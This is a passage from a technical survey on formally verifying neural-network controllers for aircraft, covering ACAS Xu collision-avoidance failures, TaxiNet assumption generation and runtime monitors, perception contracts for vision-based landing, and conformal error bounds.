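2. For one set, compute exactly where the aircraft must have been a second earlier, given that advisory.
3. Run the network on every grid cell that overlaps those earlier positions, once for each of the five advisories that might have come before. Keep only the cells where the network really gives the advisory assumed in step 2.
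4. If a kept cell lies more than 60,760 feet out, about ten nautical miles, the intruder was still beyond the system's range. The search has then found a complete path from a normal start to a near-collision. Otherwise, repeat from step 2 with the kept cells.

If every branch runs out of earlier states, the rounded system is safe. If the search finds a path, Bak and Tran replay it on the original networks without rounding. If the original system stays safe in the replay, they halve the grid spacing and search again. They prove that this process ends by either showing that the rounded system is safe or finding a real failure of the original one.

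Their assumptions about flight favour the system. The intruder flies straight at constant speed. The drone also keeps a constant speed, follows each advisory immediately and exactly, and flies straight on "clear of conflict". The sensors make no errors. A real system would face harder conditions, so a failure under these assumptions is strong evidence against the design.

### The unsafe encounters

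The search over the full operating range usually found a failure of the original networks in less than a minute. Bak and Tran describe four in detail:

| Encounter | Drone speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late escape | 140 | 1,113 | The drone turns right as soon as the intruder is in range; they pass within 309 feet |
| Tail chase | 114 | 1,100 | The drone turns back into the path of an intruder coming from behind; they pass within 254 feet |
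| Fast drone | 964 | 1,198 | The drone keeps turning right until vertical separation runs out, when the aircraft are 498.5 feet apart |
| Slow intruder | 111 | 390 | A weak left turn becomes a strong right turn late in a 159-second encounter |

The tail chase is the most troubling case, because the system causes the danger. Based on the starting positions and speeds in the published trace, the aircraft would have passed more than 4,000 feet apart if neither had turned. Bak and Tran use this case to criticise the usual way of judging such systems, which compares the number of near-collisions with and without the system over many simulations. A system can do well on that measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

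In three of the four encounters, the intruder flies at roughly the speed of sound. These encounters are presumably rare, but they lie within the range for which the designers trained the networks. In the other, the intruder flies at 390 feet per second, about 230 knots, which is an ordinary speed for an aircraft. The advice in that encounter flips when the intruder passes directly behind the drone. At that point θ jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, even though both values represent the same direction, and Bak and Tran think this jump is the likely cause.

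Random testing would probably have missed that case. In 150 million simulations with both aircraft at the same altitude, there were about 17 near-collisions per 1.5 million runs. The slowest intruder in any of these near-collisions flew at 928 feet per second.

Bak and Tran also proved that the rounded system is safe for part of the speed range, when the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof required 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. It does not apply to the original networks. It also checks separation only once a second, and at these speeds two aircraft can cross the 500-foot zone between checks. Bak and Tran say that standard techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time.

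### Why the proved properties did not exclude the collisions

The ten properties cover only small parts of the input space. Properties 1 to 4 apply only when the drone flies at 980 feet per second or more, which excludes all four encounters. The other six each concern a single network and a particular set of inputs. Property 6, for instance, covers almost every speed and distance, but only for intruders whose heading is within 0.3 degrees of directly opposite the drone's. Comparing the ten definitions with the published traces shows that no property applies at any second of the late escape, the tail chase or the fast-drone encounter. The networks could therefore satisfy all ten properties and still behave exactly as they did in those three encounters.

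Wider coverage would not have been enough, because each property concerns a single decision, and whether an advisory is safe depends on the advisories that follow it. Suppose Reluplex had proved that the networks order a turn whenever an intruder within range is on a collision course. The late escape satisfies this requirement every second, since the system orders a right turn as soon as the intruder comes into range and keeps ordering right turns until the end. But most of these turns are weak. Given the figures in the trace and the same assumptions about flight, a strong right turn held from the same moment would have kept the drone more than 2,500 feet from the intruder's path.

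Property 3, which Reluplex did prove, has the same weakness. The two aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. In that time a strong turn moves the drone about 22 feet sideways. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, they come within 500 feet of each other whatever the network advises, so the property, though true of all 42 networks, applies too late to help.

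For the assume-guarantee rule, Reluplex supplied proofs that M₂ satisfies A, where M₂ is the set of networks and A is the list of properties. The rule also needs a proof that the rest of the system, here the moving aircraft, satisfies P under A. Nobody had given that proof, and the four encounters suggest that nobody could.

### What a sufficient set of properties would contain

A sufficient set has to be derived from the motion of the aircraft. It starts with an inductive invariant, a set I of encounter states that includes every state in which an intruder can come into range and no near-collision. For each state s in I, let Safe(s) be the advisories that keep the encounter inside I, at every instant until the next advisory, for every movement of the intruder that the model allows. The networks then have to satisfy one requirement:

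for every s in I, the advisory given in s belongs to Safe(s).

If they do, the aircraft never leave I, however long the encounter lasts. A network verifier can check this condition because it concerns single decisions, and the proof about flight is built into the definition of Safe(s). The state must include the previous advisory, because it determines which of the 45 networks runs next. The requirement must also hold throughout I, since a violation at even one state can lead to a collision.

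In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019), Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues approximated the regions in which each advisory is safe, then used Reluplex to search for cases where a network gives an advisory outside its safe region. They found thousands of unsafe advisories in networks trained for a made-up avoidance policy.

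Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, turned the idea into a complete proof method. The method starts with a proof that any controller choosing only permitted actions is safe for unlimited time, written in a logic for programs that interact with continuous motion. It then derives the matching requirement on the network and checks it with a network verifier. They applied the method to networks that tell an aircraft to climb or descend, assuming the intruder is in level flight. The requirement held for two of the eight previous advisories they examined, "do not climb" and "do not descend". For the other six, they mapped all the unsafe regions, between 5,259 and 49,428 per advisory. In one example, the network reverses a climb into a descent, and a near-collision follows six seconds later.

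The two positive results leave out "clear of conflict" advisories, and a partial search with climbing or descending intruders found failures for both. The method also requires the invariant and the permitted actions to be known beforehand, which Teuber and colleagues took from earlier work on ACAS X.

### Repairs and current tools

Bak and Tran analysed an early prototype, and their result does not extend to the original lookup table or to later versions of ACAS Xu. They suggest several repairs. Retraining the networks for a longer range would allow earlier turns, and a sixth advisory, "do not turn", could prevent a drone from turning into danger after a "clear of conflict" advisory. Designers could also keep the rounding step in the finished system, so that a proof for the rounded system would apply to the system that flies. This would answer the objection by Teuber and colleagues that the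 method analyses only a surrogate.

Julian and Kochenderfer had already made unsafe controllers provably safe in their own simplified systems. They either added fixed penalties to the scores during flight or lowered the penalty for alerts when computing the table, so that the system alerts more readily.

Verification has become much faster. Bak and Tran report that HorizontalCAS took 227 processor-hours to verify. Their own method took about a minute for the larger ACAS Xu networks at the same two fixed speeds, though it verified only the rounded system. Four closed-loop verifiers took part in the 2026 round of an annual friendly competition, which had 12 benchmarks. Such tools generally prove safety only up to a fixed time, as Teuber and colleagues point out, and their approximation errors become a problem for large sets of starting states.

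*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes the ten properties from 2017, as 186 problems on the same 45 networks, with a limit of 116 seconds each. In 2017, Reluplex took about 110 hours to prove property 1 on 41 networks. Solving all 186 problems would still check only single decisions.

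## TaxiNet: working out what a camera network must guarantee

The ten ACAS Xu properties did not rule out collisions because nobody had derived them from the way aircraft move. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) derived such requirements for an experimental Boeing system that steers an aeroplane along the centre line of an airport taxiway. They used the controller and the aircraft's motion to calculate what the neural network that interprets camera images must output for the aircraft to stay on the taxiway.

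The network, TaxiNet, has 24 layers and takes a colour picture of 360 by 200 pixels as input. It returns the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the line. The controller uses both numbers to choose whether to steer left, steer right or go straight. The aircraft moves, and the camera takes another picture. Boeing set two system-level properties. The aircraft must never be more than 8 metres from the centre line, because it would be off the taxiway. It must also never point more than 35 degrees away from the line, because a larger angle would make it hard to manoeuvre.

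On 11,108 test images, TaxiNet's average error is about 1.2 metres and 7.9 degrees. Centre lines have standard shapes and colours but, according to a draft of the paper by Păsăreanu and colleagues, skid marks, poor light and bad weather can make them hard to see. As with the camera on the water tank, nobody can define the full set of images a requirement would have to cover.

### Leaving the network out

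Păsăreanu and colleagues split the system into two parts. M₁ consists of the controller and the aircraft's dynamics, which have known models. M₂ consists of the camera and TaxiNet. An algorithm computes the assumption A about M₂ from M₁ and the safety properties, without using the network or any images. Engineers who use the assume-guarantee rule usually propose A themselves and then check whether it suffices.

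Three of the four researchers had worked in the opposite direction in 2018, building a contract for a network from its training data. Their paper left open how such a contract relates to the safety of the whole system. An assumption computed from M₁ is, by construction, sufficient for that safety.

The researchers analyse M₁ under two views of perception. In the optimistic view, every estimate equals the true state. The analysis finds no errors, so the controller is sound when the network is perfect. In the pessimistic view, the estimates can be anything, whatever the true state. This covers errors from any cause, including fog, glare and deliberate attacks on the network. M₁ is unsafe in this view, so the algorithm works out which sequences of estimates would keep it safe.

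### A taxiway with nine states

The algorithm needs a finite model, so the researchers divide both numbers into zones. In the coarsest version, the aircraft's position is "centre" within 2.7 metres of the line and otherwise "left" or "right". Its heading is "straight" within about 11.7 degrees of the line and otherwise "left" or "right". That makes nine states, written here with the position first. For example, (right, straight) means the aircraft is to the right of the line and roughly parallel to it.

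The controller has only three commands, so the nine possible estimates fall into three groups:

| Command | Estimates that produce it |
|---|---|
| Turn right | (left, left), (left, straight), (centre, left) |
| Go straight | (left, right), (centre, straight), (right, left) |
| Turn left | (right, right), (right, straight), (centre, right) |

The aircraft model is just as simple. If the aircraft is heading straight, a turn moves it one zone sideways and leaves it pointing that way. If it already points to one side, "go straight" moves it one zone in that direction, and a turn back straightens it without changing its zone. Turning further the same way breaks the 35-degree limit. Moving outward from an outer zone breaks the 8-metre limit.

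Suppose the aircraft starts at (centre, straight) but TaxiNet reports (centre, left). The controller turns right to correct the reported heading, and the aircraft ends up at (right, right). Only a left turn is safe from there, because going straight takes the aircraft off the taxiway and turning right breaks the heading limit.

### The weakest assumption

The weakest assumption permits every sequence of estimates that keeps M₁ safe and forbids all others. To compute it, the researchers describe each component as a labelled transition system, a finite set of states with named steps between them. The algorithm has five stages:

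1. **Compose.** Combine M₁ with an error automaton, a version of the safety property with an extra error state that the system enters when it violates the property. Then hide every step that does not belong to the interface between M₁ and M₂. For TaxiNet the interface consists of true states and estimates, so the steering commands disappear from view.
2. **Propagate errors backward.** If a hidden step leads to the error state, mark the state before it as an error too, because nothing outside M₁ can prevent that step. Do the same for a step that announces a new true state, because the camera can only observe where the aircraft is. Afterwards only an estimate can lead directly to an error. At (right, right), for example, the estimate (centre, straight) itself now leads to the error state, before the aircraft has moved.
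3. **Determinize.** Merge all the states that M₁ could be in after the same visible history. If even one of them is an error, the merged state is an error.
4. **Complete.** If a merged state lacks a step for some label, add one that leads to a "sink" state where everything is allowed. M₁ never takes these steps, so the assumption has no reason to restrict them.
5. **Remove errors.** Delete the error state and every step into it. The rest is the assumption.

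Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that M₂ satisfies this assumption exactly when M₁ and M₂ together satisfy the safety property. So if a network violates the assumption, the modelled aircraft can leave the taxiway or turn too far.

The modelled aircraft can reach seven of the nine states, since it never gets to (left, right) or (right, left). In each one, the assumption permits the estimates that produce a safe command:

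| True state | Safe commands | Permitted estimates |
|---|---|---|
| (centre, straight) | any | 9 of 9 |
| (centre, left) | right, straight | 6 of 9 |
| (centre, right) | left, straight | 6 of 9 |
| (left, straight) | right, straight | 6 of 9 |
| (right, straight) | left, straight | 6 of 9 |
| (left, left) | right | 3 of 9 |
| (right, right) | left | 3 of 9 |

A second algorithm turns each row into a local requirement on the network. For (right, right) it reads:

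if the aircraft is more than 2.7 metres to the right and points more than 11.66 degrees to the right, then the estimate is (right, right), (right, straight) or (centre, right).

Only (right, right) is correct. The other two estimates are wrong about the heading or the position but harmless, because they also produce a left turn. The table permits 39 of the 63 combinations of true state and estimate, whereas requiring perfect accuracy would permit only seven.

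Local requirements also make testing easier because each applies to one labelled image at a time. The assumption describes sequences, so testing against it requires images in the order a camera would record them. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that if the camera and network meet every local requirement, they satisfy the assumption. They also suggest training networks to meet these requirements instead of matching the exact state, but leave that experiment to future work. They report that Boeing is using the requirements to help decide what to demand of its networks.

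Finer zones make the model larger, but the assumption stays small. These sizes are for an assumption about estimates alone:

| Distance zones | Possible estimates | States in M₁ | States in the assumption | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 15 | 261 | 13 | 0.13 |
| 15 | 45 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.14 |
| 51 | 153 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 |
| 101 | 303 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.5 |

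These figures depend on how many different outputs the controller distinguishes. The number of layers or parameters in TaxiNet has no effect on them, because the computation doesn't use the network. A system with many continuous outputs could still be too large for the method, and the researchers acknowledge that state explosion remains a problem.

### A monitor that receives only estimates

The researchers did not prove the other premise of the rule, that the camera and TaxiNet satisfy the assumption. They call a formal check infeasible because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera and its surroundings precisely. Instead, they propose enforcing the assumption with a runtime monitor that checks each estimate before the controller acts on it.

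A monitor can't use an assumption that mentions true states, because the aircraft has no direct access to its true state and relies on TaxiNet to estimate it. The researchers therefore run the algorithm again with only the estimates visible. The resulting assumption is generally stricter, because determinization now merges situations that differ only in where the aircraft is, and the merged state counts as an error if any of those situations is dangerous.

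Suppose the aircraft might start at either (centre, left) or (centre, right). A perfect network would identify the heading, the controller would straighten the aircraft, and an assumption that includes true states would permit this. A monitor without access to the true states must reject any estimate that produces a turn, since each turn is dangerous from one of the two starting states. Going straight leads to (left, left) or (right, right), and no command is safe in both. The monitor would therefore reject every sequence of estimates by the second one, even from a perfect network.

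This problem does not arise in the published three-zone model, where the aircraft has a known starting state and each command has a single outcome. The monitor's seven states match the seven true states that the aircraft can reach. The monitor in effect uses dead reckoning, starting from the known position and updating it with each command that the estimates produce. The accuracy of its verdicts therefore depends on the accuracy of the model of the aircraft's motion.

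That model omits speed, wind and the exact heading. In it, an aircraft at (centre, straight) that keeps going straight stays on the centre line forever. But "straight" includes a heading error of 10 degrees. At 5 metres per second, a speed used in several later TaxiNet studies, an aircraft pointing 10 degrees off the line drifts sideways by about 0.9 metres every second and is 8 metres from it after about nine seconds. A working network would report the drift, and the controller would correct it. But if the camera froze on a picture of the centre line, TaxiNet would keep reporting (centre, straight), and the monitor would let the aircraft roll off the taxiway, much as the tank's monitor missed a thermometer stuck at 70.

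In the researchers' model, a forbidden estimate triggers an abort. In her 2023 talk *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Pasareanu describes this response as moving to a "safe fail state". For a related kind of check, she gives the example of handing control to the pilot. She also notes the drawback that the monitor keeps the aircraft safe by preventing the system from operating. The proof does not cover what happens after the abort. The controller has no "stop" command, so someone would have to show separately that an aircraft at (right, right) can brake, or that a pilot can take over, before it reaches the edge.

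### How often the monitor would step in

To estimate how often TaxiNet would violate the assumption, Păsăreanu and colleagues counted its errors on the 11,108 images, which Boeing supplied. The results for heading were:

| True heading | Images | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
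| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

They put these rates, and the corresponding rates for distance, into PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in systems with random steps. Their model replaces the camera and network with a random draw of an estimate, using the probabilities measured for the true state. It treats errors in distance and heading as independent.

By the measured rates, TaxiNet gets both values correct only about 31% of the time at (right, right), but it meets the local requirement about 74% of the time because many of its errors are harmless. The remaining 26% chance of an unsafe estimate is the highest in any state, compared with about 3% at (left, left). TaxiNet's most common mistake on the centre line also takes the aircraft to (right, right), because it reports a left heading for 30% of the images with a straight one and the controller responds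 by turning right.

PRISM confirmed that the modelled aircraft with the monitor never breaks either limit. It also showed that the probability of violating the assumption tends to 1 as the number of steps grows. With the published rates, the seven-state model gives about an 8% chance that the monitor has stopped the aircraft by the second estimate, and about a 50% chance by the tenth.

The probability tends to 1 because even a small chance of error at each step adds up. How fast it rises matters more. When the researchers compared two versions of TaxiNet, the probability rose much more slowly for the more accurate one. In the draft, they suggest that developers could use these curves to judge a network by how often it would force an abort. By that measure, TaxiNet is far from usable with this controller and monitor, at least in such a coarse model.

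### The probability of leaving the taxiway

The companion study *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, CAV 2023) calculates how likely the aircraft is to break a limit, instead of requiring certainty. It uses the same images and the same random model of perception, but with five distance zones instead of three. PRISM computes the probability that an aircraft starting on the centre line leaves the taxiway or turns too far within a given number of steps. The method is still compositional because the error rates come from testing the camera and network on their own.

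The study also tests a different kind of guard, which inspects neuron values inside the network. The researchers had extracted rules that link certain patterns in these values to errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If an image produces such a pattern, the system discards the estimate and takes another picture. After a set number of failures in a row, it aborts or, in a more elaborate design, slows down or alerts an operator. About 82% of the images pass. The network identifies the correct heading zone for 76% of these, compared with 70% of all images, and the correct distance zone for 66%, compared with 62%. The guard also lowers the calculated probability of breaking either limit.

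Păsăreanu and colleagues report that aborts would be very rare. Their published code allows ten failures in a row, and if each picture has a 0.179 chance of failure, the probability of ten in a row is about 3 in 100 million. But this calculation assumes that each picture fails independently. Two pictures taken moments apart from the same spot show the same shadows and skid marks, so a second failure is much more likely after a first. Aborts would probably be far more common than the model predicts.

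The error rates are estimates from a limited sample. The researchers calculated confidence intervals to account for this, but could not analyse more than four steps within two hours. Without the intervals, PRISM could analyse 30 steps in under a tenth of a second. The intervals also leave out errors that never occurred in the data, though those errors may still be possible.

Both calculations assume that the images are representative, meaning that each is an independent sample from a distribution that never changes. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, tested what happens when the light changes. They divided Boeing's images into bright and dark ones and found that TaxiNet identified the heading zone correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. They then built a separate table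 of error rates for each and modelled 20 steps in one kind of light followed by 20 steps in the same or the other kind. The aircraft starts at (centre, straight) with a probability of at least 90%:

| Light in the first and second 20 steps | Worst-case probability of breaking a limit |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% |
| Bright and dark mixed at random | 30.7% |

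The last row gives the result an engineer would calculate without separating the images by lighting. That result would make the system seem quite dangerous at all times, although most of the danger comes from the dark. A data set with more bright images would have made the same network look safer without changing how it behaves at night.

Watson and colleagues join the segments with a probabilistic version of the Hoare triple. Let φ and ψ be conditions on how likely the aircraft is to be in each state. The statement {φ} C {ψ} {ε} means that if φ holds before segment C, the probability of breaking a limit during C is at most ε, and ψ holds afterwards if no limit was broken. If φ holds both before and after, it acts like an inductive invariant, and the probability of failure over k repetitions of C is at most

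1 − (1 − ε)^k.

For bright segments, the researchers proved this with ε = 0.01, so ten segments, or 200 steps, have at most about a 10% chance of failure. If bright and dark segments can come in any order, their best published value of ε is 0.306, and the bound reaches 77% after four segments. The bound overstates the true risk, and Watson and colleagues advise taking their absolute error probabilities "with a grain of salt" because the models are so abstract.

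### Replacing the camera with a second network

Since 2024, several groups have used taxiing to test the approach that Păsăreanu and colleagues avoided, which is to model the camera. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) uses a generative network to produce the image the camera would take from a given position and heading. It joins this network to the one that interprets the image, forming a single eight-layer network. The inputs are a few numbers instead of thousands of pixels, so a verifier can analyse the closed loop as it would for ACAS Xu. The study checks whether the aircraft stays on the runway and whether it converges to the centre. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) uses the same kind of camera model and also covers the time between control steps.

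Taxiing is now a fairly standard benchmark for this approach. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* includes a problem based on the combined network, in which tools check that the network's output stays close to that of a simpler, piecewise linear model. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses taxiing only to measure how faithful its generated images are. It runs its verification procedure only on emergency braking, which it calls the benchmark that remains open.

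These proofs cover motion in much finer detail than the nine-state model, but they apply only to images that the generative network can produce. For example, they don't cover skid marks if the network never produces them. The combined network is also much smaller than the 24-layer TaxiNet, because the researchers who devised this approach simplified both of its parts to make verification possible. Păsăreanu and colleagues instead use an assumption that covers any image, but they give up proving that the network satisfies it.

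Other studies still allow for perception errors but look for weaker or more practical guarantees. *SAVER* (2024) adds random noise to every pixel and runs simulations in which the aircraft starts 5 metres from the centre line and taxis for 100 metres. It found that the system cannot achieve a probability of at least 90% of bringing the aircraft within 1 metre of the line. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) replaces the aircraft with a small simulated robot with a camera, and uses held-out images to calibrate how uncertain the network's estimates are. *GUARDIAN* (2026) presents a safety filter for when an attacker manipulates what the aircraft observes.

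The requirement on the network depends on the controller, so engineers can also change the controller. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) compares controllers that respond more or less strongly to the estimated distance and heading. The comparison uses bounds that cover 99.7% of the network's errors. A controller that reacts too strongly to the estimated distance overcorrects when the estimate is wrong and steers the aircraft off the runway. One that reacts too strongly to the estimated heading can let the aircraft drift off course while it appears aligned in the estimates.

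## Vision-based landing: testing a perception component against a contract

In the TaxiNet case, Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated the weakest assumption about the camera and network under which the aircraft stays safe, but did not prove that they satisfy it. A perception contract starts from the component's measured behaviour instead. Engineers record how far its estimates differ from the true values, describe those errors with a formula, and check whether the controller can tolerate every error the formula allows.

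Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define a perception contract as a map M that assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of allowed estimates. The map must meet two conditions:

- Conformance: for every state in a stated region and every environment in a stated range, the component's actual estimate lies in M(x). The environment is whatever else affects the image, such as light or fog.
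- Correctness: if the component could output anything in M(x) at every step, the controller would still keep the system within its required set of states.

If both hold, the real system meets its requirement, as long as the stated region includes every state the system reaches. This region can start as a very rough over-approximation of the reachable states, and the proof can then establish a much tighter one. The argument therefore isn't circular, even though it needs a bound on the reachable states before it can prove one.

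### Two conflicting demands

Suppose an aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centre line. Let x be its true offset in metres and y the camera's estimate. Once a second, the controller corrects by half the estimated offset, while wind pushes the aircraft up to 3 metres either way:

x_next = x − y/2 + w, with |w| ≤ 3.

Let the contract allow errors of up to b metres, so M(x) is the interval from x − b to x + b. The next offset is then at most |x|/2 + b/2 + 3. For an aircraft at the 10-metre limit, this bound is 8 + b/2, so the contract is correct only if b is at most 4.

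A larger b makes the contract easier for the perception component to meet but makes the proof harder. Suppose tests find errors of up to 2 metres in clear weather, 3.5 in haze and 6 when the sun is low. A contract that covers all three conditions needs b to be at least 6, but the proof fails with b that large. The proof succeeds with b = 4, but the component then breaks the contract when the sun is low.

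An engineer can resolve the conflict by forbidding landings in low sun, so that any constant b between 3.5 and 4 works. Alternatively, b can vary with the state. The proof only requires b(x) ≤ 14 − |x|, so an error of 6 metres is harmless within 8 metres of the centre line. If low sun causes such large errors only within that distance, one contract can cover all three conditions.

### Refining a contract for a landing aircraft

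Li and colleagues' algorithm, DaRePC, uses both remedies. They tested it on a simulated aircraft whose state is six numbers: three for position, two for the direction it points, and one for speed. The approach starts 2.3 kilometres from touchdown at a height of 120 metres. The aircraft must stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway, or abandon the landing.

Perception has several stages. A camera takes a picture, a neural network finds known points on the runway in it, and a geometric algorithm calculates from those points where the aircraft must be. Li and colleagues judge this pipeline to be far beyond what network verifiers can handle, so they treat it as a black box that they can only run. DaRePC works as follows:

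1. Sample states and environments, run the perception code on simulated images of them, and record the estimates.
2. Fit the contract. One regression gives the typical estimate for each true state, which becomes the centre of M(x). Another gives a radius large enough to include a chosen share of the samples.
3. Compute every state the aircraft could reach if perception could output anything the contract allows.
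4. If all these states lie inside the boxes, stop, because the contract is correct. If at some moment they all lie outside, stop and report a counterexample.
5. Otherwise, split the set of starting states, remove environments in which the estimates are far from the truth, and return to step 1.

The researchers prove that this process ends if the system meets or breaks its requirement with some margin and the fitted contract approaches the real perception function as the range of environments shrinks. They could not prove the second condition, but their tests supported it.

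Li and colleagues' other case is a drone that flies through a sequence of gates. Its model has 12 state variables, and its perception code estimates position and heading by keeping many guesses and favouring those that match the camera image. The estimate therefore depends on earlier images as well as the current state and environment. Because of this, they sampled along the planned path, and their contract is well supported only for flights close to that path.

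| | Landing aircraft | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | ambient light, angle of the sun | ambient light, fog |
| Rounds of refinement | 12 | 23 |
| Target share of estimates inside the contract | 90% | 70% |
| Share among the samples | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Share in new simulated flights | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Safe flights in the environments kept | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe flights in the environments removed | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

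Many of the environments that DaRePC removed had ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15, on a scale where normal is 1. It also removed environments with nearly normal light where the sun was roughly 14 to 23 degrees from the runway direction, because glare hid the runway points from the network. At the same sun angles, perception worked well when ambient light was only 0.4 to 0.6, because the sun made up for the darkness. Testing brightness and sun angle separately could have missed both effects.

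When the researchers widened the range of starting heights from 118–122 metres to 100–140 metres, and also widened the range of starting distances, DaRePC returned a counterexample. All 30 landings simulated from the starting states and light conditions it reported broke the requirement.

### What the proof covers and what the samples show

For the landing aircraft, the proved statement is conditional: if every estimate lies inside the contract, the aircraft stays inside the boxes. It depends on the model of flight but on no statistics. The samples have to show whether the estimates really do lie inside. If a share p̂ of n independent samples does, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the true share p. With probability at least 1 − δ,

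p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

For a gap of one percentage point and δ = 0.1%, this requires about 34,500 samples, and Li and colleagues used 40,000. Strictly, the inequality applies only to a contract fixed before sampling, but they fitted theirs to the same samples. The new simulated flights are therefore better evidence.

A larger gap is that the 90% target applies to single estimates, while the proof requires every estimate in a landing to meet the contract. In the 30 new landings, 410 of about 30,000 estimates fell outside the contract, an average of about 14 per landing. The proof's premise was therefore false in at least some of these landings, and probably in most. The aircraft still landed safely every time and left the computed region only once, presumably because a few bad estimates among a thousand have little effect on its path. However, 30 safe landings are compatible, at 95% confidence,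 with a failure rate of almost 10%.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results hold only while operating conditions follow the distribution they sampled from. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) therefore proposes verifying a probabilistic model of the closed loop, then validating that model in the environment where the system will operate. A single nested probabilistic guarantee covers both steps.

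### From the estimate back to the true state

Like the TaxiNet monitor, a running system has no access to the true state x, so it cannot look up M(x). In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) reverse the map with an inverse perception contract, which takes an estimate and the system's information about its own state and returns a set that should contain the true value.

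They built one for a real quadcopter that had to find a landing pad with its camera and switch off its motors within a box 10 centimetres wide and 5 centimetres high. A motion-capture system gave the quadcopter its own position but not the pad's. From 5,000 measurements, they trained a small neural network to output an ellipsoid around each estimate of the pad's position. The training penalised ellipsoids that missed the pad's true position. It also penalised large ellipsoids, because one as big as the room would always contain the pad but would be useless for landing.

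If the ellipsoid is small enough to fit inside the box, the quadcopter lands. If not, it flies towards the ellipsoid's centre, stops at the surface and measures again. A short geometric argument proves that whenever the ellipsoid contains the pad's true position, the motors stop inside the box. The quadcopter landed correctly in all ten trials. With a tiny fixed ellipsoid, which made it rely on its first measurement, it succeeded once. The improvement is clear, but ten successes cannot rule out a failure rate of 25%. The researchers also note that a new measurement may be no better than the last.

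Claims about how often the ellipsoid contains the true value again depend on sampling. Sun and colleagues prove an upper bound on the miss rate, but the bound includes a term proportional to √(p/N), where p is the number of learned values in the network and N is the number of training samples. Their network has roughly 10,000 learned values, twice the number of samples, so the bound is probably too loose to help. The measured miss rate of 0.19% is better evidence, but it comes from a test of only about 300 measurements. It also rose to 11.05% when the researchers increased the camera's buffer from one image to five, which made the images lag further behind the motion-capture data.

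### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a sample of past errors into a bound on the next one, whatever the network and whatever the shape of the error distribution. Suppose engineers make 99 test flights and record the largest perception error in each. They want a bound for flight 100. If the hundred flights are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely, then the new flight's error is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest recorded error. In general, for N flights and an allowed failure probability α, the bound is the recorded error with rank

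(N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

The 95% is an average over flights. If one flight in 20 takes place in low sun, the bound could fail on every one of those flights and still hold on 95% of flights overall.

Successive images in a flight tend to share errors, as with TaxiNet, so individual images are not exchangeable. The example therefore uses the largest error in each flight. Engineers could instead compute a separate bound for each time step and add up the failure probabilities. With 90 steps and a total failure probability of 5%, each bound would need 99.94% confidence, which requires at least 1,799 flights, compared with 19 for a bound on the largest error in a flight.

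Treating a flight as one sample also accounts for feedback within it. A bad estimate changes the aircraft's path and therefore its later pictures, but this also happened in the test flights. Feedback becomes a problem when the controller changes after calibration. If engineers respond to the bound by installing a more cautious controller, the aircraft flies through different states, the camera captures different views, and the new flights are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) describes this shift in closed-loop control and handles it by dividing the states into regions and correcting the bound in each. The correction is necessary because the errors can differ from those in the calibration data even within one region.

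Statisticians have weakened the exchangeability condition. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give some past observations more weight than others, which reduces the loss of coverage when the data drift. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, prove that the method extends in theory to any joint distribution, including one that the system's own actions keep changing. They call the most general case "exceedingly impractical to compute", but derive usable algorithms for some kinds of feedback. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), practical use is still limited because the necessary quantities are hard to evaluate, especially in high-dimensional spaces.

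### Bounds that depend on the state

A single error bound for the whole flight has to allow for the worst moment, even in states where errors are smaller. In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) divide the possible states into regions and compute a conformal bound for each. They split a total failure probability of α among the regions, so with probability at least 1 − α, every error in a run stays within the bound for the region where it occurs.

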